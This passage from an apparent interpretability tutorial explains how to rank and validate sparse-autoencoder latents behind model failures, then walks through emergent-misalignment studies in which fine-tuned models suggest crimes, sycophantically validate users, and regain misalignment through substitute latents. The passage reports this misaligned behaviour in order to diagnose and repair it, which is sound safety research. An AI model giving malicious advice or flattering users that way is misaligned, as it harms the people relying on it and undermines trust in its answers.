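The comparison favours COAR because the test resembles its training data. To find the exact effect of removing one filter, someone can simply remove it. COAR is more useful for predicting the effect of removing many components together, including the sets that Shah and colleagues removed to repair classifiers. Most of their evidence comes from zeroing weights in image models, with smaller experiments on the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

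COAR can also miss the kind of redundancy in the toy model. If each latent is missing from 5 percent of runs, b's weight is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29

and c's is 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09. These are closer to the single-ablation effects of 0.2 and 0 than to the Shapley values of 1.1 and 0.9, because both latents are missing together in only one run in 400. The regression would predict a loss of 0.38 from removing both, when the true loss is 2.

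Removing half of the latents in each run would give weights of exactly 1.1 and 0.9 here, but a real model might not produce sensible output with half its latents missing. Even those weights couldn't show that b and c replace each other, since a sum of separate contributions has no term for a pair. Adding the term k_b × k_c would capture this interaction. There are too many pairs to do this for all of them, but it is practical for a short list of suspected latents.

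### Small sets that a ranking misses

Because of redundancy, the smallest set that fixes a failure can include dimensions from far down the ranking. Suppose the toy model also has a hundred minor latents that each add 0.005 to the score, bringing it to 4.5. The model gives the wrong answer whenever the score is above zero. Ranked by single ablation, a comes first, b second, the minor latents next, and c 103rd.

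Removing the top 102 latents leaves a score of 0.8, so the model still gives the wrong answer. Removing only a, b and c brings the score to −0.5 and corrects the answer. All three are needed, yet one of them ranks below a hundred latents that are not. Removing latents in rank order until the answer changes would eventually work, but the resulting set of 103 would make the failure look spread across the whole representation.

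Whether a set of dimensions is essential also depends on which output is being measured. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) modifies a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model so that it can do extra internal computation before each token. A separate probe takes the state at the first generated token, a vector of 5,376 numbers, and predicts whether the model's eventual answer will survive that extra computation. Ablating the probe's inputs would rank them by their importance to this prediction, but the model might use quite different dimensions to produce the answer.

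### When to test sets

If ablating latent A alone lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.2, A matters to this failure under that replacement value, whatever else is going on in the model. If the score barely changes, A may still matter, because a duplicate latent or a later component may compensate for its removal.

With one extra forward pass, an investigator can remove all the shortlisted latents together and compare the drop in score with the sum of their individual effects. In the toy model, the drop is 4 and the sum is 2.2. If the numbers differ by more than about a fifth (a rule of thumb, not an established threshold), the investigator should test the latents in groups before interpreting the ranking. A joint drop much larger than the sum points to duplicates, and a much smaller one suggests that several latents depend on one another. Interactions in opposite directions can cancel out, so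 agreement between the two numbers is reassuring but not conclusive.

This check can't detect a duplicate that never made the shortlist. The investigator should also remove the top-ranked set and rank the remaining latents again, particularly if the wrong answer survives the removal or if a large gradient estimate shrinks under exact ablation, as b's did. Testing every pair is practical with about 50 suspects, which form only 1,225 pairs. With 1,250 latents, testing all 780,625 pairs would take more than two hours at 100 passes per second, so testing random subsets is better.

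## Testing whether the top-ranked dimensions cause the failure

Some latent will always rank highest, even when nothing on the list caused the failure. A latent can rank highest by chance, or because removing it damages the model in general. Six tests help distinguish these cases from a real cause, and the first uses new prompts.

### Held-out prompts

The simplest test is to measure the top latents again on failing prompts that were not used to produce the ranking. This test matters most for rankings that average over prompts, because the top of a long sorted list tends to include latents whose estimated importance is high by chance.

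Suppose 100,000 latents have no average effect, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the largest estimate will be about 4.4 standard errors above zero, and the top ten will average 3.9. If effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ranking uses 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, so a latent with no average effect would lead the ranking with an apparent effect of about 0.22. An estimate 4.4 standard errors above zero would be overwhelming evidence for a single latent chosen in advance, but it is what we would expect by chance for the largest of 100,000. The largest estimate would average about 3.2 standard errors above zero with 1,000 latents and 2.2 with 50.

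Real latents don't fit these assumptions exactly. Zero-ablation affects only active latents, so usually fewer than 100,000 can reach the top of the ranking. But a latent that is active on only two or three of the prompts can reach the top because of one unusual prompt, and assuming normal noise underestimates how often this happens.

Splitting the sample removes the advantage of luck. The investigator ranks the latents on half of the prompts and measures the top ten on the other half, where a latent that led by chance has an expected effect of zero. The threshold for significance also falls. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5 percent requires 4.9 standard errors when testing 100,000 latents, but only 2.6 when testing ten. (Halving the sample makes each standard error about 1.4 times as large, which still leaves a net gain.)

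Guo and colleagues kept selection and test prompts apart in this way and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs for the same purpose. These are synthetic copies of the features that serve as a baseline for chance. Neither procedure shows what happens when someone intervenes on the selected latents.

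A latent passes if its effect keeps its sign and most of its size on the new prompts, since some shrinkage is normal. It fails if the effect drops to around zero or reverses. Rerunning the same ablation on a single prompt gives the same score, so the original result has no sampling noise. A failure on other prompts therefore doesn't invalidate that result, but it means the diagnosis may apply only to the original prompt.

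New prompts should also have new wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified the connections in GPT-2 Small that matter most for making verbs agree with their subjects, separately for each of 1,000 prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose important connections barely overlapped. A ranking from one group could pass a test on new prompts from that group and fail completely on prompts from the other.

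*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a latent's effect on the output can depend on how the prompt is worded. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 Small and, on the name-completion task from the earlier sections, found latents that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts with that answer. When he reworded the prompts ("After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was Mary who handed ..."), the latents stayed strongly active, but the average drop was only 0.42 logits. For the "Sid" latent, the drop went from 0.85 to 0.08.

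Munigety describes this as a loss of about half because he compares 0.42 with a baseline of 0.89. That baseline comes from a later section and is apparently for the same condition as the 0.67. Compared with 0.67, the loss is a little over a third. Either way, finding a latent active on a new prompt doesn't show that it still matters there.

### Resampling the prompts

A bootstrap measures how much the top of the list depends on which prompts were used. The investigator stores each latent's effect on each prompt, draws the same number of prompts with replacement, then averages the effects and ranks the latents again. This takes no further forward passes. After 100 repeats, the investigator can compare the top-k lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either. Two top-ten lists that share seven latents have an index of 7/13, or 0.54.

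If none of 100,000 latents has any effect, the top scores are nearly tied, and resampling the prompts adds enough noise to reorder them. Only about one of the original top ten would remain in the top ten after resampling. High overlap is therefore evidence that the ranking isn't pure noise. It can't replace a split sample, though, because every resample draws on the same prompts. A latent that ranks high because of one unusual prompt will often stay near the top, since about 63 percent of resamples include that prompt.

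Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran 100 bootstraps for each of three small language models on three tasks. They selected connections between components rather than selecting latents. The average Jaccard index was 0.561, equivalent to two top-ten lists sharing about seven entries. They suggest 0.8, or roughly nine shared entries, as a tentative minimum for calling a result stable.

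New datasets from the same source gave a higher overlap, 0.790. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts, which makes it a harsher test than collecting new data.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much the effect of one connection in GPT-2 Small varies between prompts. For exact ablations, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean, and for gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean requires averaging over 25 prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 100 if it equals the mean.

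Selected sets can overlap little for reasons other than noise. On one task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method selected sets of connections with a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet each set disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts. Redundancy could explain this, because different sets can carry the same information.

### Removing the top k against matched controls

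Next, the investigator removes the top k latents together and checks whether this does more damage than removing random sets of k latents. The random sets need to be drawn from latents that are active on the same prompts, because most latents are inactive there and almost any active set would look important by comparison.

They also need a similar edit size, which is the length of the vector that the ablation subtracts from the residual stream. Matching latents one by one doesn't guarantee this. Two edits of lengths 3 and 4 combine into one of length 5 if they are perpendicular, but length 7 if they point the same way.

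Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran this test on Gemma-2-2B. In a labelling task, the prompt paired arbitrary labels with sets of trigger words, and the model had to give the label for the words in a query. In a copying task, it had to repeat the word that had followed an earlier sequence. They selected latents that were active on at least 90 percent of examples and removed them at the final position, using only prompts the model had answered correctly. Each comparison used 20 control sets of latents with similar activation frequency and strength.

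| Task and SAE type | Latents removed | Accuracy after removal | Average accuracy after removing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Labelling, ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

The first row clearly passes the test. The control sets had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the selected set was almost 19 standard deviations below their average. The effect in the last row is also statistically clear, but the model still gave nearly all the right answers, so those five latents contribute without being the main cause. The model and tasks were the same for both SAE types, but someone with only the ReLU dictionary might have concluded that copying is spread widely across the representation.

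If the selected set is no different from the 20 controls, it still has a one-in-21 chance, or 4.8 percent, of doing more damage than all of them. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes 99 controls.

Matched controls matter for single latents too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each single-token latent with five other latents of similar activation size, at the same positions and on the same target token. The single-token latents did more damage even in the quarter of cases with the weakest activations, so activation size can't fully explain the difference.

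A set of top-ranked dimensions passes the test if editing it weakens the wrong answer far more than the control edits do, and by enough to matter. If the control edits weaken it about as much, the effect is probably due to the size of the edit.

### Contribution and necessity

A latent contributes to an answer if removing it lowers the score, and it is necessary if removing it changes the answer. Munigety tested the difference by removing his name latents in larger and larger groups.

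| Latents removed | Average margin for the right name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

He concludes that the latents contribute but aren't necessary, because the network has redundant ways to find the name. The evidence that they contribute is good. Removing one latent lowers the margin on the relevant prompts by 0.67, or about 18 percent, and has almost no effect on other prompts. The remaining margin is usually large, so no single latent is necessary for most answers.

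The evidence for redundancy is much weaker. The ten latents that Munigety lists each correspond to a different name, and each prompt has only one right answer, so removing all ten takes away about one relevant latent per prompt. The latents have an average effect of 0.65 in his list. If they affect ten of the 16 names, and the names are equally common, the average margin should fall by 10/16 × 0.65, or 0.41, which is close to the observed drop of 0.39.

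The experiment with ten latents seems to have mostly repeated the single ablations on different prompts. It doesn't show what would happen if the model lost every latent that supports "Mary". To test that, the investigator would rank latents on prompts where "Mary" is the answer and remove the top ones together. The known backup heads for this task could still keep the effect small.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained linear probes on SAE latents from two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool, such as a search function, at a given step. They then zeroed the top latents and counted how often the probe's yes-or-no decision flipped. Zeroing ten latents flipped 4 of 10 decisions for GPT-OSS, while zeroing 200 flipped only 1 of 10 for Gemma.

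Tatsat and Shater take this as a sign that the signal is concentrated in GPT-OSS and distributed in Gemma. Ten decisions per model are far too few to support that, as the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 12 to 74 percent for GPT-OSS and under 1 to 45 percent for Gemma. The GPT-OSS probe also reads only 200 latents, while the Gemma probe reads 2,000, and a probe with more inputs can spread its weight more thinly even if the two models work alike.

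The ablation changes only the input to the monitoring probe. The language model never runs with the latents removed, so the result can't show what causes its tool calls, as the paper acknowledges. For a linear probe, the result can be calculated without running the ablation, because zeroing latent i lowers the probe's raw score by wᵢzᵢ, the probe's weight on that latent times the latent's activation. Testing the model itself would mean removing the latents while it generates its next action and checking whether it still calls the tool.

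### Keeping only the top k

Removing the top k latents tests whether they are necessary for the failure. To test whether they are also sufficient, the investigator keeps them, replaces every other latent in the layer, and checks whether the wrong answer persists. The SAE's reconstruction error should stay in place, as it does in a removal test.

Researchers often score the result by its faithfulness, which Wu and colleagues define using a pair of prompts. Adapted to a failing prompt and a counterfactual version of it, the formula is

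faithfulness = (kept score − counterfactual score) / (full score − counterfactual score)

Here the kept score is the score on the failing prompt when only the top k latents keep their activations and the others take their counterfactual values. If the full score is 1.5, the counterfactual score is −0.5 and the kept score is 1.1, the faithfulness is (1.1 + 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5), or 0.8. The ideal value is 1. A value above 1 can mean that some of the replaced latents opposed the wrong answer.

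The toy model from the earlier sections, with a score of 3a + 2 max(b, c) − d = 4, shows why it is worth testing what happens when only one dimension is kept, as well as when it is removed. Removing only b lowers the score by just 0.2. Keeping only b gives a score of 2, half the total, because b gives the max term its full value even without c.

A set passes if its faithfulness is near 1, the model still gives the wrong answer, and random sets of the same size do worse. The investigator should also run the model with none of the latents kept. If it still answers 9.11, that may be its default answer, and getting 9.11 with the top k kept is only weak evidence that those latents cause the failure.

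Faithfulness is unreliable when its denominator is small. If the selected components miss the full score by 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 or 1.1 when the two prompts' scores differ by 2.0, but −1 or 3 when they differ by 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that the extremely poor faithfulness scores on some prompts came mostly from how the metric is defined, not from a bad selection of components.

Failing a test that keeps only the top-ranked latents is weaker evidence against a latent than failing a removal test, because a latent can cause an error and still need the rest of the representation to produce it. In Munigety's SAE, the fifteen name latents accounted for 31 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7 percent for the whole dictionary, so keeping only those fifteen would discard most of what the model represents about the rest of the sentence.

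### Strengthening as well as weakening

If a latent causes the failure, strengthening it should make the wrong answer more likely, and weakening it should do the opposite. The investigator can multiply its activation by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and plot the score. A stronger test is to add the latent on prompts that the model gets right and see whether the model then makes the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues measured steering in both directions using a central difference:

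[F(h + εd) − F(h − εd)] / 2ε

The central difference, [F(h + εd) − F(h − εd)] / 2ε, estimates how strongly the output score F responds to a latent, where h is the original activation vector, d is the latent's direction and ε is the step size. It averages the responses to raising and lowering the latent, which works well for small steps but can hide a difference between them. In the toy model, raising b from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.0 to the score, while lowering it to 0.5 subtracts only 0.2 because c takes over. The central difference is 1.2 per unit, but the score changes by 2.0 per unit when b is raised and 0.4 per unit when it is lowered, so it is better to report both rates.

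The sign of each latent's direction also needs checking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests SAE latents in a toy network, describes an early version of its steering code that always increased a latent, on the assumption that it pointed the same way as the true feature. When the two directions are opposed, increasing the latent steers away from the feature instead of towards it.

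A latent passes if changing its activation within its normal range raises and lowers the score as expected. If raising and lowering the activation both reduce the score, the edit is probably just disrupting the model.

A latent can cause the failure on one prompt but not on others. Hoang and colleagues removed each latent in many contexts and compared which logits changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that varied along a few directions. Latents linked to copying or following a rule usually had effects with no simple pattern.

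A latent that helps the model copy a word from the prompt supports a different token each time, so adding it to a new prompt won't necessarily produce "11". A latent that passes the other tests and fails this one may still have caused the original mistake, but it would be unreliable for steering.

### Damage to unrelated tasks

A latent can pass all of these tests because the model uses it for almost everything. Suppose a latent represents "this token is a number". Removing it might stop the model from answering 9.11, but it would also ruin the model's arithmetic. The latent contributes to the failure but doesn't explain why the model fails on this prompt and succeeds on others.

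*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a specificity ratio, which is the drop in the targeted output divided by the average absolute change in all other outputs. The changes are absolute so that rises and falls don't cancel. A similar ratio works for a language model if the investigator measures every task in the same units, such as logit differences. The values below are invented.

| Latents removed | Drop in the wrong answer's score | Average absolute change on unrelated tasks | Ratio |
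|---|---|---|---|
| Set P | 1.2 | 0.05 | 24 |
| Set Q | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.5 |

P and Q reduce the failure equally, but only P looks specific to it. Q is more likely to be a set of dimensions the model always needs. The ratio can mislead when the denominator is tiny, so the raw changes should appear next to it, along with the same figures for the matched controls.

The choice of unrelated tasks affects the result. For 9.8 versus 9.11, a reasonable set would include ordinary text, arithmetic, other questions in the same format, and decimal comparisons that the model gets right. New errors on those comparisons after removing the latent would be particularly informative, because they would mean that the latent supports correct comparisons as well as incorrect ones. Munigety found that removing a name latent hardly affects prompts with other names. This is evidence of specificity within one task,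 but it doesn't show whether the latent matters outside that task.

### Latents near the cutoff

After finding an important latent, an investigator will often want to know its downstream effects, such as which latents it activates in the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that this part of an explanation can be unstable. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, zeroing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer's SAE in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in activations. Even reducing a latent's activation by a tenth changed the set of active latents in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

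The TopK cutoff causes this. When a latent's raw score is just below the cutoff, a tiny increase makes its activation jump from zero to about the value of the cutoff. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no such jump, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5 percent of the change.

An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. The usual version assumes that the same latents stay active after an ablation. Li instead added the predicted changes to every latent's raw score and reapplied the activation cutoff. On one pair of sparse autoencoders, this reduced the median relative error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121.

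The corrected predictions matched the model's output less closely than the uncorrected ones. When Li inserted them into the model on a test of subject–verb agreement, the average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected predictions and 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents switch on and off, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of the effect, but Li's test held that error at its old value.

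A long list of newly active latents can accompany a small change in what the model does, which affects claims such as "latent A activates latent B, which promotes 11". Before relying on such a claim, the investigator should check how far B was from the activation cutoff and ablate B directly. An exact ablation ranking based on the output score isn't affected, because it reruns the model after each removal.

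Some of the disagreement between training seeds has the same source. Li translated attribution graphs from one SAE to another trained with a different seed. The translation recovered 85 percent of the original graph (measured by squared size) using all of the second SAE's latents, but 47 percent using only the active ones. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of that difference. The experiments cover only small models, and the output and seed tests cover only the 70-million-parameter one.

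### Naming a latent

A latent starts out as an index number, and researchers usually name it from three kinds of evidence. They read the texts on which it is most active, multiply its decoder direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it directly promotes, and ask a language model to describe it from the top examples. Tatsat and Shater used the first and third of these, and checked each description against the texts with the strongest activations.

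Checking a latent's description against its strongest examples is a weak test, because a description based on those examples will fit them. The latent may respond to something else at lower activations, which are far more common. Absorption can also keep a latent from activating on inputs that fit its description, as with the "starts with S" latent that was inactive on "short". The list of promoted tokens shows only a latent's direct effect on the output, so it can be meaningless for an early latent that acts through later layers.

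Some labels also don't explain why a latent is predictive, even if they correctly describe the texts that activate it. One of the top Gemma latents for predicting whether an agent needs a tool is labeled "high-freq common words, punctuation". One of the top GPT-OSS latents for predicting the risk of a tool call is labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges".

An investigator can test a name by using it to predict the latent's activity on new inputs. Suppose the proposed name is "software version numbers", which could plausibly explain why the model ranks 9.11 above 9.8. The latent should then be active on "Python 3.11" and inactive on "a price of 3.11 dollars". Near misses like the price are more informative than random text, which falls outside almost any name. The new inputs should also cover the latent's whole range of activations, not just the highest.

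Any reading of the results should account for how rare the concept is. If the latent is active on 90 percent of version-number tokens and 10 percent of other tokens, it looks accurate in a test with equal numbers of each. But in text where 1 percent of tokens belong to version numbers, only about 8 percent of its activations would be on them.

Ten of Munigety's name latents perfectly separated 50 prompts where their name was the right answer from 200 where it didn't appear. Such an easy test can make a label look more accurate than it is, because a latent that meant only "Mary is mentioned" would also pass. His earlier comparison is more convincing because the latents were much less active when the same name was in the prompt as the wrong answer.

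Separation also stayed perfect on the reworded prompts, even though removing the latents had less effect there. So even when a name correctly predicts when a latent is active, we still have to test what the latent does. If "software version numbers" is the right explanation for the 9.11 mistake, removing that latent should help the model compare 9.8 with 9.11 but do little to fix mistakes unrelated to versions. Strengthening it should make the model more likely to choose 9.11 on prompts it had answered correctly.

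## Worked cases from failure to diagnosis and repair

### Misaligned completions at OpenAI

A language model trained to give bad advice on one subject can start giving malicious answers on others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, earlier in 2025 by training models on insecure code.

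In two studies, OpenAI researchers looked for the latents responsible for model failures. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, measuring misalignment as the share of answers to 44 prompts that a grader model judged misaligned. They ranked 2.1 million SAE latents by how much their average activation rose with fine-tuning, kept the top 1,000, and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. For the most promising latents, they then adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that could be used to cause misalignment in GPT-4o and reverse it in the fine-tuned models.

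The strongest of the ten ranked only tenth by activation. The others ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd, so a search limited to the top 100 would have missed six of them.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest latent "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, including the rest of their behaviour.

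That explanation fits the steering results, though no single latent explains all of the misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm latent did reduce accuracy. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the pattern produced by any one latent.

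### Ranking latents from paired completions

The activation ranking supplied candidates, but the important ones were identified mainly by steering. The method also requires two closely related models, one with the problem and one without. In their December 2025 study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing built a ranking from the misaligned model alone.

Their model had been through fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They sampled it on prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes didn't, and collected 35 pairs of completions, one bad and one good for each prompt. They then estimated how much each latent in a middle layer contributed to a completion C:

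δᵢ(C) = average over prompt tokens t of −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation vector at token t, ā is its average over a large set of prompts, and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient gₜ measures how the completion's log-loss changes with aₜ. Log-loss is negative log-probability, so the minus sign makes δ positive when the latent's departure from its average made C more likely.

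The importance score compares the bad completion C with the good one, C′:

attribution difference for latent i = average over pairs of [δᵢ(C) − δᵢ(C′)]

Both completions follow the same prompt, so aₜ − ā is the same in both terms and only the gradients differ. The formula is therefore the gradient estimate of a mean ablation, except that it averages over tokens instead of summing. The output score is the log-probability of the bad completion minus that of the good one. Invented values for a single token show how it works.

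| Latent | Activation minus its average | Gradient, bad completion | Gradient, good completion | δ, bad | δ, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| J | 5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| K | −1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Dimension J is the most active and contributes most to the bad completion, but it contributes equally to the good one, so it does not affect the difference between them. Dimension H makes the bad completion more likely relative to the good one. Dimension K is below its average, which made the bad completion more likely, so strengthening K would be the way to reduce misalignment.

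A positive attribution difference therefore doesn't show which way to steer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered the misaligned model away from each top latent, which would be the wrong direction for a latent like K. If any such latents reached their top 100, they would have looked useless or harmful in the test.

The ranking also can't explain why one sample turned out bad and its partner good. The model was in the same state at the end of the prompt both times, and the difference came from random sampling. The ranking can identify latents that made bad completions more likely.

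### The "provocative" latent

To test the ranking, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences. They weakened each one in the misaligned model and strengthened it in a separate, aligned model, and GPT-5 graded the answers. They did the same for the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models.

More latents from the attribution list than from the activation-difference list could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this unsurprising, since only attribution is designed to estimate causal influence. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, because it changes many things at once.

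A repeat of the study examined a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, this time using 148 pairs of completions. The attribution list again beat the activation list.

The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. It was also the strongest latent on either list for steering an aligned model towards each kind of failure, raising misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. (The post doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, which could be very different.)

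This latent most directly promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". Long political arguments activate it most, and steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. They concluded that one feature for provocative or over-the-top content can push a model into both failures.

The same latent may rank first for both misalignment and undesirable validation because the two failures have a common cause. It may also rank first because it makes all kinds of answers more extreme, and a grader looking for bad behaviour finds more of it in extreme answers. Steering with the latent on unrelated tasks would help separate these explanations. If it also makes recipes and weather reports hostile, it controls tone in general, and its first place in both rankings is weaker evidence of a common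 cause.

### Repairing the model

The most direct repair is to weaken a latent while the model runs, if that latent supports misalignment. Another is to strengthen a latent that fine-tuning weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published the same month, covers the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice.

Strengthening the latent that fell furthest worked best, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested. This latent, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The texts that activate it are mostly instructions and explanations.

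Many of the latents that best repaired the models had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when weakened in the original model, though the toxic persona latent could both cause misalignment and repair it. An investigator who searched only for latents that cause the failure could therefore have missed the most effective repair.

Wang and colleagues also repaired a misaligned model without using latents. The model had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 percent, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. This suggests that unrelated good data suppresses the broader misbehaviour without fully undoing the original training.

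Latents may still help detect the problem. When only 5 percent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared with 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent the misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice and looked for latents in layer 20 whose activation had changed. They then steered these latents, kept those that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one, and selected the 20 with the strongest effects. They did not use attribution to select the latents.

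They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × penalty

For a latent that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is max(0, z − z₀)², where z is its current activation and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2, the penalty is 0.25 when z rises to 2.5, 1 when z rises to 3, and zero when z falls. For latents that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to falls instead. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

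Without the penalty, 40 percent of answers on a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, this fell to 21 percent. At 100,000, it fell to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, cutting misalignment from 38 to 3 percent while keeping incoherence close to normal.

The 20 latents found with financial advice also worked for other subjects. Across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still gave bad advice on the subject they were trained on, nearly as often as before. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted this result because it means the penalty blocked the spread of misalignment without preventing the model from learning.

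Penalising random latents, or the ones whose activation had changed most, worked less well or not at all. This is good evidence that the steering tests had picked out latents that matter during training.

The protection held for one epoch (one pass through the training data). As Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties.

The researchers suspected that the model was bypassing the blocked latents, possibly through the unrestricted later layers. But misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they inserted the original model's layer-20 activations as the retrained model wrote each token, so the signal must already have been present by that layer. They ran the latent search again and found new latents in layer 20 that could steer the model. Blocking both the old and the new latents kept misalignment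 lower over several epochs.

The blocked latents therefore had substitutes, like the duplicates in the toy model, except that these developed during training. Anyone using a penalty like this for more than one epoch would need to keep testing the model and repeat the search when misalignment starts to return.

### What the OpenAI case leaves open

Dupre la Tour and Mossing validated their ranking only by steering. They report no full ablation of the ranked latents, so it is unclear how well the estimates match the actual effects of removing them. Checking this would take little compute. Ablating each of the top 100 latents and recomputing the probability of 70 completions takes 7,000 forward passes, or 70 seconds at the 100 passes per second assumed earlier. The 148 pairs would take about five minutes. This would still be feasible on a large model even if it were a hundred times slower.

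Steering an aligned model towards misalignment shows that amplifying a latent can produce misaligned answers, but not that the latent caused the misaligned model's own answers. Weakening the latent in the misaligned model tests this more directly, although steering can push the latent well below the value that an ablation would give it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found that a latent's ability to induce misalignment didn't predict its ability to reverse it. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a latent that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant made 62 percent of the aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. But in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the latents that induced misalignment most strongly didn't consistently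 repair the misaligned models.

Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between a latent's place in the activation ranking and its steering effect. They read descriptions of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and picked about 30 per model that seemed related to misalignment. Only a fifth of the latents they picked could induce misalignment. In three models, they compared their picks with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool of top-ranked latents. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers at the best steering strength that kept incoherence to 10 percent or less.

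| Model | Random latents | Latents chosen by description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 2.22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20% | 3.28% |

Steering with the random latents had almost no effect, although they had all shifted a lot during fine-tuning. Reading the descriptions evidently contributed more than the order of the ranking. Vetter and colleagues didn't test attribution differences, so it is still unknown whether the advantage that Dupre la Tour and Mossing reported would hold in these models.

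Wang and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment is a fairly easy case to audit. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. If nobody has noticed a failure yet, an investigator has no bad completions to pair with good ones.

### Bible verses and decimal numbers

In October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce released Monitor, an interface for inspecting Llama 3.1 8B. It shows which neurons are active on a prompt, groups them by theme using written descriptions, and lets the user switch groups off. One of their demonstrations examined the model's false claim that 9.8 is less than 9.11.

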